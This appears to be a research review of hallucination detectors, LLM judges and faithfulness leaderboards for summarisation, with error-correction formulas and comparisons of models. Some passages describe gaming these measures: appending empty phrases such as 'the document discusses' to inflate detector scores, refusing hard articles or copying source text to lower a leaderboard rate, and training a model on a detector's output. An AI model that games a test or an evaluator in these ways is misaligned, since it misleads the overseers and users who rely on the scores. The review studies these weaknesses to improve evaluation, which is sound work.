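Splitting summaries into claims didn't help consistently. It raised HHEM's score by 14 points on FaithBench but lowered it by more than 8 on TofuEval, and the large version of MiniCheck did better on average with whole summaries. The prompt made as much difference. Qwen-2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, averaged 67.4% as a judge with the FACTS prompt and 75.3% with the step-by-step one. A team that reports a hallucination rate from an LLM judge therefore needs to publish the prompt as well as the judge's name.

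### A judge that sees human labels

Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, in which an LLM judge classifies a summary after being given other models' annotated summaries of the same article. The prompt includes the passages that annotators marked, the labels they chose and the parts of the source they referred to. Since *FaithBench* has ten summaries of every article, the researchers could test the judge on each summary while showing it the other nine.

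With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o reached 79.5%, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model reached only 60.8%, about the same as its best score without examples. A majority vote among several judges did no better than o3-mini alone. With more examples in the prompt, the judge caught many more hallucinations but passed slightly fewer good summaries.

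The human notes probably work in part as an answer key. Different models often make errors on the same passage, so a judge that has seen one marked error can recognise a similar one. It can also learn what these particular annotators counted as an error, including any mistakes they made, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in *FaithBench*. FaithJudge suits testing many models on a fixed set of articles. A hospital or newspaper could not use it to check a summary of a new document, because nobody has annotated other summaries of that document.

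This is how the verdicts of FaithJudge with o3-mini compare with the human labels:

| Human label | Flagged as hallucinated | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 |

### Correcting a rate for detector error

Even a fairly accurate detector can distort a hallucination rate. In the table, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations, a sensitivity of 81.3%, and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries, a specificity of 86.7%. Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, of which 100 contain a hallucination. At those rates, the detector would catch about 81 of them and wrongly flag about 120 of the other 900. The observed rate would be about 20%, twice the true rate, and most of the flagged summaries would contain no hallucination.

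If *p* is the true rate, then

observed = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed rate of 20%, the true rate would be *p* = (0.20 + 0.867 − 1) / (0.813 + 0.867 − 1), or about 10%. For an observed rate of 15%, it would be only 2.5%. Two models with similar observed rates could therefore have true rates that differ fourfold.

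When hallucinations are common, the detector's errors make the measured rate too low instead. Among the *FaithBench* summaries that annotators labelled either unwanted or consistent, 66% were unwanted, but FaithJudge flagged only 58%. With these error rates, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below about 42% and too low when it is above that.

The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates put into it, and these come from the unusually hard articles in *FaithBench*. A detector should make fewer mistakes on ordinary articles. If its sensitivity there were 90% and its specificity 98%, an observed rate of 20% would mean a true rate of about 20%. Applying the *FaithBench* error rates to an easier set can even produce a negative estimate, which happens whenever the observed rate is below 13%.

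With only 203 consistent summaries, sampling error could easily put the estimate of specificity off by five percentage points in either direction, and the true rate behind an observed 20% could then be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The correction also assumes that the detector is equally accurate for every model it checks. It may well miss more of a strong model's errors, if those are subtler, which would make that model look better than it is. A usable correction requires human labels for a random sample of the same summaries that the detector has scored, with enough from each model to estimate the detector's error rates on that model separately.

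### Detectors since late 2025

The newer detectors score higher, though mostly on different tests. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict on a claim and explains it. They started with public pairs of documents and claims and had DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, write its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each. They then discarded an example if

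- the verdict was wrong;
- the explanation did not make the model they were training more confident of the right answer; or
- the example did not help that model with at least half of a varied set of test cases.

This reduced 52,000 examples to 28,000. After training on these, the model went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, the right format and explanations that led an untrained model to the correct verdict.

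Si and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "faithful" and "hallucinated". The F1 score for a category combines the share of the detector's labels for that category that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table gives average scores over twelve datasets, which include summaries, answers to questions and claims that need several steps of reasoning to check.

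| Detector | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| o3 | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 |
| FactCG | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 |

FaithLens led GPT-5.2 by only 0.3 points, and GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the twelve datasets. But checking about 1,200 claims cost roughly $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. The ten-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 suggests that LLM judges have improved a lot since the comparison by Tamber and colleagues.

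None of these figures can be judged directly against the 77.4% in that comparison, because the measure is different and Si and colleagues used a cleaned benchmark. Other researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled. Removing such examples raises scores, but ambiguous claims will still occur when a detector is in everyday use. Splitting the claims further changed the average scores by half a point at most, probably because most of the claims were already short.

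*Just Ask Jev* (2026) presents Jev, a detector for alignment failures, including hallucination. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On six hallucination tests, the median AUROC was 0.823 with a generic question and 0.867 with a question written for the purpose. On RAGTruth, a question about faithfulness raised AUROC from 0.788 to 0.880.

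Although the paper treats hallucination as an alignment failure, these scores are weak evidence of whether a model is aligned. In several of the tests, Jev had to detect when a small Llama model had wrongly accepted a claim. The Llama model accepted 91–97% of claims and Jev did not see its verdicts, so, as the paper acknowledges, Jev was in effect checking the claims against the documents itself. In conversations with several turns, a model adopted a false detail that the researchers had planted, then mentioned it in its final reply only to withdraw it. Jev still wrongly rated a hallucination as more likely than not. A developer would presumably want a model to correct itself like this, so penalising the correction would be a mistake.

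### When the label is wrong

A detector that disagrees with a human label may be right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on two older collections of news summaries, SummEval with 1,600 summaries and QAGS-C with 235. Each judge agreed with the human labels on 86–89% of summaries. Two of the researchers then reviewed all 41 disputed cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both judges had contradicted the original label, the researchers sided with the judges in 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. The other gains were between two and four points, and those for SummEval assume that the 142 unreviewed cases would follow the same pattern.

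The procedure favoured the judges. The two researchers saw the judges' reasons before deciding, and a fluent explanation can persuade a reader who would otherwise have accepted the sentence. If the researchers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote decided the label, and the judges' verdicts counted as two of the five votes. Nobody reviewed the summaries on which the judges and the original label agreed, so any errors they shared went unnoticed. The study gives good reason to doubt the old labels, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

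Lenient labels can also put detectors in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues found that human verdicts on a summary follow the average quality of its sentences. They point out that a detector can then top a ranking by averaging too, while a stricter one loses marks for flagging errors that the annotators let through. They found the same tendency within single sentences in TofuEval, one of the four datasets that Tamber and colleagues used, where the human verdict on a sentence matched the average of its parts better than it matched the worst part.

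### Scores that rise without a better summary

A detector might agree with human labels for the wrong reasons, for example because faithful summaries tend to share more words with their sources. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six detectors for this problem. They first trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. A summary counted as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if the classifier was confident and wrong. All six detectors did worse on the hard summaries. The drop was largest for SummaC and for QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers. These results are consistent with the detectors relying partly on surface features, though some of the hard summaries may be mislabelled, which would lower any detector's score.

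In a more direct test, Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors and compared human corrections with GPT-4 rewordings intended to preserve the facts. A good detector's score should rise after a correction and stay level after a rewording. QuestEval's score barely changed after corrections. For most of the others, adding an arbitrary sentence from the source to the faulty summary raised the score about as much as fixing the error, or more. MiniCheck's score often fell when GPT-4 used a negative to rephrase a sentence without changing its meaning. Only the scores from the LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, consistently distinguished corrections from harmless changes.

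The researchers also tested whether the detectors could be manipulated. They looked for phrases that were common in high-scoring summaries, then added "the document discusses" to the end of each summary. The phrase adds no information, but it raised the scores of SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck by roughly 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as a real correction did. Adding a sentence saying that the summary agrees with the document had a similar effect. In one hand-picked example, that sentence raised AlignScore's rating of a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. The judge's scores hardly changed. Anyone who used one of the weaker detectors to rank models or choose training examples could end up favouring summaries with empty phrases over accurate ones.

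### True statements that the source lacks

A different weakness of LLM judges is that their prior knowledge can affect their scores. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, with summaries that either repeated the false statement or gave the true one. Only the summary with the false statement was faithful to the altered article. The judge usually scored the faithful summary higher, but by a smaller margin than with unaltered articles. It scored the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered articles. Such errors were still rare, but the researchers advise caution with fiction, disputed subjects and facts that have changed since the judge's training.

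Judges do much worse when an addition is true but the source doesn't mention it. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built a test of 1,336 summaries. They started with summaries that people had marked as correct or had corrected by removing errors. They left some unchanged, added a true description of a person or place to others, and added a false description to the rest. The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factually correct. The table shows the percentage of summaries in each group for which GPT-4o got both answers right.

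| Summary | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| With a true addition | 40.5 | 21.8 |
| With a false addition | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| With no addition | 50.6 | 73.4 |

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it better at recognising clean summaries but much worse at catching true additions. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5 classified 41% of the true additions correctly with 14 billion parameters and 18% with 72 billion.

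One article describes a health study in Scotland, and the altered summary calls Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom". GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, wrote that the phrase was factual but irrelevant, then judged the summary faithful. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of its errors by hand, and in 19 it had relied on its own knowledge or treated the added information as coming from the article. Having the judge look up evidence for each claim separately fixed about half of those 19, but even the best such method classified only 48% of all true additions correctly.

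The added descriptions are artificial, and a judge choosing only between "supported" and "unsupported" would have an easier task. But FaithJudge made the same kind of error on summaries written by models, passing 50 of the 84 that contained benign hallucinations. This matters when the user has asked for a summary with nothing from outside the document. If a summary of the asthma trial adds the drug's true approval date, a judge whose training data included that date may not flag it.

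## Leaderboards that rank models by hallucination rate

Leaderboard operators give many models the same documents and prompt, run one detector over the summaries, and publish the share of each model's summaries that the detector flags. Vectara's widely used *Hallucination Leaderboard* covered more than 130 models by 2025. The company Galileo runs a rival index with a different task. According to *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*, models in that index must find particular information in passages of up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4o judges each answer several times.

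### The original test

Vectara opened its leaderboard in November 2023 with 1,000 short documents, most of them news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Tamber and colleagues give the median length as about 217 words, and a quarter of the documents had 42 words or fewer. Vectara prompted each model to use only the document and to write a concise summary of its core information. Vectara's detector, HHEM, scored each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counted as a hallucination.

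Vectara counted answers of five words or fewer as refusals. It calculated every model's rate on the 831 documents that all the models had summarised, so no model could gain an advantage by refusing the hard ones. But one model with an oversensitive content filter could remove documents from every model's test. Vectara had left out explicit material, but some filters still reacted to individual words.

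The first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* listed eleven models, from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo at 3.0% to Google's PaLM at 12.1%. Vectara later switched to a new version of its detector, which it announced in Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*. For six models, the answer rates and average summary lengths are identical in the tables of November 2023 and August 2025, so Vectara had evidently rescored the same summaries. Their hallucination rates, in per cent, changed a lot:

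| Model | November 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Claude 2 | 8.5 | 17.4 |

The gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 grew from 5.5 points to 15.6, although the summaries had not changed. The later figures are probably more accurate, because in Tamber and colleagues' comparison the open version of HHEM-2.1 averaged 65.8% balanced accuracy on whole summaries, compared with 59.8% for HHEM-1.0. But 65.8% is still modest for a detector used to rank models whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point.

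By August 2025 the scores had clustered. Twenty-five models had rates below 2%, and the leader, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B, had a rate of 0.6%, or about five flagged summaries out of 831. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with about 16 flagged summaries, ranked ahead of GPT-4.1 and well ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. Vectara gave this clustering as one reason for building a new test.

Rates on the old leaderboard were approaching zero partly because its detector missed errors that people could find. Bao and colleagues took the 75 articles in *FaithBench* from this leaderboard, and their annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries (40%). The leaderboard flagged only about 12 GPT-4o summaries in its whole set (1.5%). Unless the annotators were much too strict, or the GPT-4o summaries in the two tests differed greatly, the detector missed more than half of the errors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the annotators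 found about 55 bad summaries, while the leaderboard flagged 23.

### The redesign

Vectara introduced the new leaderboard in late 2025. Its 7,731 articles cover law, medicine, finance, sport and several other fields, and Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. A typical easy article is a news feature in which the writer describes her panic attacks. One of the hard ones, from a technical manual, explains how the voltages on a chip's pins determine the order in which a device tries to start up. According to *hallucination-leaderboard*, a guide to the project by the software company DEV.co, the articles range from 50 to 24,000 words and the detector is HHEM-2.3, a commercial version.

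Under the new, stricter prompt, the model must not infer anything, use its own knowledge or add a preamble. The summary must keep the passage's tone and be no more than a fifth of its length. If the model cannot summarise the text, it must reply with a set sentence saying so.

The table compares rates on the two sets for some of the models that Vectara singled out.

| Model | Old set, August 2025 | New set, late 2025 |
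|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning effort), 4.9% (minimal) | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version) | over 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not listed | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not listed | 13.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, went from 44th place to first with almost the same hallucination rate, because the other models' rates rose so much. Vectara changed the articles, the prompt and the detector together, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each change contributed to the rise.

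CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a vendor's article that draws on the leaderboard, gives second-hand figures for newer models. The smaller model, GPT-5.4 Mini, again had the lowest rate at 5.5%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

In the new set, Vectara found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles. This is partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. A summary can be up to 200 words for a 1,000-word article and up to 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article. Few models will use the whole allowance, but even moderately longer summaries would raise the rate per summary if each claim were just as likely to be accurate.

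### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara noted that Gemini 3 Pro, with its outstanding reasoning ability, did not reach the top 25, and that the other well-known "thinking" models in the table all had hallucination rates above 10%, but it did not explain why. CodingFleet goes much further and says a "reasoning tax" doubles or triples hallucination in every model family.

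Models differ in much more than how long they reason, so a fair test has to compare versions of the same model, or at least closely related models. The August 2025 table contains several such pairs. The rates are again percentages of summaries.

| Model | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal, high) | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| o4-mini (low, high) | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (off, on) | 4.4 | 4.5 |
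| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental (standard, thinking) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek, first versions (V3, R1) | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek, later versions (V3-0324, R1-0528) | 8.0 | 7.7 |

Only the first DeepSeek pair fits CodingFleet's claim. GPT-5 had about 12 flagged summaries with more reasoning, down from 41. The Claude pair differs by about one summary and the Gemini pair by about four, which could easily be chance. So reasoning does not generally make summaries of short news articles less faithful. It might for long and technical ones, but the list of models above 10% doesn't show whether it does, because it compares different models with one another.

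Some reasoning models may have higher hallucination rates partly because they write longer summaries, which give them more chances to make errors. QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 202 words per summary and had a hallucination rate of 16.1%, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard model of the same size from the same developer, averaged 68 words and had a rate of 3.0%. If errors are independent and the number of claims grows with length, tripling the length would raise 3.0% to about 9%, which accounts for a little under half of the gap. But length can't explain the gap in the first DeepSeek pair, since R1 wrote shorter summaries than V3. GPT-5 also made fewer errors at high effort than at minimal effort, even though its summaries were longer.

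The detector may also cause some of the difference. A model that reasons about a text may state conclusions that follow from it but do not appear in it. Those statements are faithful under the usual definition, but they break the new rule against inference, and a detector may classify them as unsupported. Some evidence suggests that the choice of detector matters. On the old leaderboard, DeepSeek's R1-0528 had a rate of 7.7% and GPT-4o 1.5%. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reverses the order, with 9.78% for R1-0528 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. Its rates also cover answers to questions and descriptions written from data, and its judge was itself a reasoning model, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. A better test would have one model summarise the new articles with reasoning on and off, and have people label a sample of both sets of summaries.

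### What the score rewards besides faithfulness

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles, because Vectara's new leaderboard calculates each model's rate only on the articles that the model summarised. If a model that would hallucinate in 100 of 1,000 summaries refuses 50 articles, including 40 of those 100, its rate falls from 10% to 6.3% (60 of 950). Vectara publishes an answer rate beside the hallucination rate so that readers can notice refusals. It also left models with answer rates below 95% out of its chart of the top 25, though the model in this example would meet that threshold with an answer rate of exactly 95%.

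Identifying refusals is also difficult. The set refusal sentence in the new prompt is seven words long, so the old five-word rule would have counted it as a summary. Vectara must now recognise refusals in some other way. Under the old rule, Vectara would presumably also have checked a long explanation of why a model could not help for hallucinations.

Shorter summaries also help lower a model's hallucination rate. In August 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.7% with summaries averaging 65 words, while Claude 4 Sonnet had a rate of 4.5% with summaries averaging 116 words. If Claude 4 Sonnet had averaged 65 words with the same number of errors per word, about 2.6% of its summaries would have contained an error. Length would account for roughly half of the gap between the two models. But a weak model can have a high rate even when its summaries are short. Google's old Flan-T5-large averaged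 only 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%.

Copying sentences from the source is the surest way to score well, and Vectara acknowledges in its FAQ that a program that did this would have no hallucinations. It replies that it measures only consistency with the source, that a model that only copied would do badly at everything else, and that nobody should use the hallucination rate on its own.

*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that pruning can make models copy more, even when no one intends it. Pruning sets many of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero so that it takes less computing power to run. The researchers removed half the weights from five models and had the full and pruned versions summarise news stories, legal terms and reports of medical trials. On automatic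 measures, the pruned models had a significantly lower risk of hallucination in 284 of 300 comparisons, although the researchers had expected that pruning might do harm.

The pruned models' summaries also shared more words with their sources. As the researchers removed more weights, from 10% up to 50%, the measured hallucination risk fell and the overlap eventually rose. For Mistral 7B, the correlation between risk and some measures of overlap reached −0.97. The researchers suggest that pruning destroys some of what the model retained from training, so it relies more on the document.

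Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured. SummaC, one of the detectors they used, seems to rely partly on shared words, so it would score copied text higher anyway. The researchers therefore had people compare summaries of 100 news articles by the full and pruned versions of two models. The table shows how many articles each version summarised worse on that point.

| | More hallucinations | More important omissions | More repetition |
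|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, full | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama-2 7B, pruned | 14 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B, full | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 10 | 13 | 5 |

The drop in hallucinations looks real for Llama-2 but could be chance for Mistral. Both pruned models also left out more information and repeated themselves more. A leaderboard that counted only hallucinations would rank the pruned Llama-2 above the full model, even though many readers would prefer the full model's summaries. The correlation also doesn't prove that copying reduced hallucinations, since pruning changes a model in many other ways.

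Copying might also explain why some very small models do well on Vectara's old leaderboard. Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 3.7%, slightly below Claude Opus 4.1's 4.2%. Vectara published the summaries from the old test, so researchers could check this by measuring how much of each is copied directly from the source.

Vectara argues that a model which departs from the passage has failed to follow instructions, and will therefore struggle with other instructions too. The first claim is right, because the prompt calls for nothing from outside the passage. The leaderboard can't test the second, which is a prediction, because its rate doesn't cover length, tone or any other part of the request. A model that copied the first fifth of every article would obey all four of the new prompt's rules and have a rate near zero, even though its summaries would leave out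 the rest of the article.

CodingFleet's figures give some reason to doubt Vectara's claim that the rate is a good guide to how truthful a model is overall. Claude Opus 4.7 had a fairly high rate on Vectara's test but ranked second to Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's Omniscience Index, where models score well by admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. This is one model on two tests, but a model can clearly be good at not inventing answers from memory and worse at sticking to a document. Neither test shows whether a false statement is a mistake or dishonest.

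### How large a gap has to be

Even a perfect detector would give slightly different rates on different random samples of articles. For a rate *p* measured on *n* articles, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a hallucination rate of 10%, the margin of error is ±2.0 points for 831 articles and ±0.7 points for 7,700. For two models at that rate, the margin for the difference between them on the larger set is about ±0.9 points if their errors are unrelated. It will usually be smaller, because both models summarise the same articles and tend to fail on the same ones.

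Detector error doesn't shrink as the number of articles grows. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 10% of their summaries, and a detector catches 80% of those summaries for both models. It correctly passes 98% of the first model's good summaries but only 95% of the second's, perhaps because the second paraphrases more freely. The leaderboard would show hallucination rates of 9.8% and 12.5%. The detector causes the whole 2.7-point gap, which is about three times the margin for sampling error. On a crowded leaderboard, that gap could separate two equally faithful models by many places.

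Gaps of a point or two therefore mean very little, even when they are statistically significant. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 3.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 13.6% deserves more attention. The detector flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 3.4% of the good ones. If its false alarm rate were no higher for Gemini 3 Pro, at least ten of that model's 13.6 points would be real errors. But that is a large assumption, because the two models may write very differently. On the old leaderboard, replacing the detector changed the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 by about ten points.

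Tamber and colleagues checked the old rankings against human labels for the ten models in *FaithBench*. When every kind of hallucination was counted, the leaderboard put 16 of the 45 model pairs in the opposite order from the annotators. A random order would get about 22 wrong. FaithJudge, which is given human notes on other summaries, got six wrong. These difficult articles were selected partly with HHEM, so the leaderboard probably orders models better on ordinary ones. Nobody has published a similar check for the new set and detector.

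### A private test run by a seller

Vectara sells hallucination detection. The post that introduced the new leaderboard ends by offering readers the company's detector and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and high rates for famous models are good advertising for both. Vectara has also entered its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which ranked fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%, as scored by Vectara's detector. These commercial interests make outside checks more valuable, though they don't show that the company has skewed the results, and its staff have published evidence of the detector's weaknesses.

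Those checks are now harder to carry out. Vectara released the documents and summaries from the old test, and versions of that dataset are still public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It keeps the new articles private, which DEV.co says is meant to stop developers from fitting their models to the test. The concern is reasonable, because a model trained on the test articles could summarise them well without becoming more faithful elsewhere.

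Privacy doesn't protect the detector in the same way. An open version of HHEM is freely available, so a developer could train a model to write summaries that it scores highly. Vectara said that no model on its old leaderboard had been trained on its detector's output, but acknowledged that this might happen in future. A model trained this way might become more faithful, or it might learn to copy more and to avoid phrasings that the detector scores poorly. Independent annotators could tell which had happened if Vectara gave them confidential access to a random sample of the new articles and each model's summaries of them.

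## Benchmarks that score faithfulness and instruction-following together

Users want a summary that is faithful to the document and follows their instructions. Vectara's hallucination rate measures only faithfulness, so some researchers have combined the two in a single score. Hong and colleagues' Hallucinations Leaderboard averages scores from tests of faithfulness and instruction-following. In FACTS Grounding, by Jacovi and colleagues at Google, an answer instead earns credit only if it both addresses the request and is faithful to the document.

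Averaging the two scores can make a different model look better than requiring each answer to pass both checks. Suppose one model follows every request but is faithful in only half of its answers, while another follows the request in 75% of its answers and is faithful in 75%. Both average 75%. If every answer has to pass both checks, the first model scores 50%. The second scores between 50% and 75%, depending on how often its two kinds of failure occur in the same answer. Averaging lets instruction-following make up for false statements, which doesn't help someone relying on the summary.

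### A faithfulness score made from nine tests

Hong and colleagues tested 20 open models in 2024, none of them large by today's standards. Their faithfulness score gives equal weight to nine tests.

| What the model has to do | Tests | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise news articles | XSum, CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-L |
| Answer questions about a passage | RACE, SQuAD 2.0, NQ-Swap | Accuracy or exact match |
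| Follow instructions | IFEval, MemoTrap | Accuracy |
| Judge whether a given answer is hallucinated | FaithDial, HaluEval | Accuracy |

Summarisation therefore makes up only two ninths of the score. Like other forms of ROUGE, ROUGE-L measures shared words and can miss a wrong figure. None of the nine tests directly counts false statements in a summary.

NQ-Swap comes closest to the idea of faithfulness used here. It pairs each question with a supporting passage in which another name replaces the original answer. In one passage, Hugh S. Johnson replaces Jason Marsden as the voice of Max in *A Goofy Movie*. When Hong and colleagues asked who played Max, the base version of Llama-2-7b answered "Jason Marsden", which is true but isn't the answer in the passage. The chat version answered "Hugh S", following the passage as the prompt required.

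### IFEval and MemoTrap

IFEval consists of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. Examples include using no commas, writing the whole answer in lower case, and giving two responses separated by six asterisks. Zhou and colleagues made each prompt by adding one to three such instructions to a basic request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then edited every prompt by hand.

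For the strict score, a program checks each response exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also tries removing formatting asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and passes the response if any version complies. This avoids failing a response just because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass an answer that exceeded a word limit, because removing a line shortens the answer. On the strict measure, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions in 2023 but satisfied only 76.9% of the prompts, since one broken instruction fails the whole prompt.

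The program doesn't check whether an answer is true. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program only counts the words, so a response of the same length with the wrong name, city and year would get the same mark.

Later benchmarks use more varied instructions and combine them in more complex ways. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) lists FollowBench, IFBench, ComplexBench and CFBench among them. CFBench mainly uses an LLM judge with a checklist. IFEval is still used, for example to measure instruction-following as a capability in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report on the risks of advanced models.

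MemoTrap tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with something it has memorised. For example, a prompt might ask for a saying that ends in the word "lunch" and then begin "Better late than". A model that writes "never" has followed the familiar phrase instead of the instruction. Larger models can do worse on this kind of test. Hong and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million parameters, beat versions ten and twenty times its size on the instruction tests, which they attributed mainly to the larger models' stronger memory. *Inverse IFEval* extends the idea to other habits models learn in training.

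MemoTrap is more relevant to summaries than IFEval is. A model that replaces an unusual detail in a document with a more familiar one makes much the same mistake as a model that gives a proverb its usual ending instead of the one requested. But writing the requested number of paragraphs, as IFEval can require, has little to do with whether those paragraphs are faithful, and IFEval has as much weight in the score as either summarisation test.

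### What the score showed about tuned models

Hong and colleagues compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with tuned versions that had further training. The table shows how many points each tuned model gained or lost against its base model. The factuality score averages six other tests, and in most of them the model answers questions or judges statements from memory.

| Tuned model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
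|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Falcon-7b-Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |
| Vicuna-7b | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Zephyr-7b-beta | −2.5 | −0.3 |

The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models more faithful, and suggest that it may also make them somewhat less factual. The table gives mixed support for both claims. Vicuna and Zephyr became less faithful by this measure. However, the researchers use Zephyr as their example of a model with preference training, which may have had a different effect. OpenHermes, which has the same base model as Mistral-7B-Instruct, improved in both faithfulness and factuality, so any trade-off is not inevitable. The models also differ in their training data and methods, and only controlled experiments can separate the causes.

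Part of the gain in faithfulness follows from how the score is defined. It is an average of nine tests, some of which measure instruction-following. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score rose from 38.6 to 43.3. A model that gained 20 points on IFEval alone would gain 2.2 points in faithfulness, nearly half of Mistral's gain, even if its summaries didn't change. Instruction tuning is meant to improve instruction-following, so higher scores on those tests are to be expected. Hong and colleagues attribute Mistral's gain mainly to instruction-following and summarisation.

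The summarisation part of the gain is ambiguous too. The XSum prompt is a request for one sentence, with no examples. A base model might well keep writing after that sentence, which would lower its ROUGE-L score. A tuned model that stopped there would score higher even if its sentence contained the same error.

Hong and colleagues also ran the detector FactKB on summaries by four of the base models and their tuned versions, and its results sometimes conflicted sharply with the combined score. On XSum, the FactKB score of Llama-2-7b fell from 80.8 to 47.6 after chat tuning, and that of Llama-2-13b fell from 77.3 to 49.2, although both models had gained on the faithfulness score. Tuning raised Mistral's FactKB score on XSum by 18 points and Falcon's by 28. On the CNN/Daily Mail articles, no model's FactKB score changed by more than five points.

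The researchers left these results out of the main score because FactKB rated the larger Llama model below the smaller one, which did not fit the trend elsewhere. FactKB may be unreliable here, and the unexpected ranking is a reason to check it against human labels. But replacing it with ROUGE-L doesn't show whether tuning made the Llama summaries more or less faithful.

### An eligibility check

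FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, December 2024) has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private. Each contains a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, run up to 32,000, and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Contractors wrote the requests, which include requests for summaries, answers to questions and rewrites. In one, the user wants a summary of the outcomes for three kinds of complication in a study of pregnancy after the age of 40. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed creative writing, specialist knowledge or complex reasoning.

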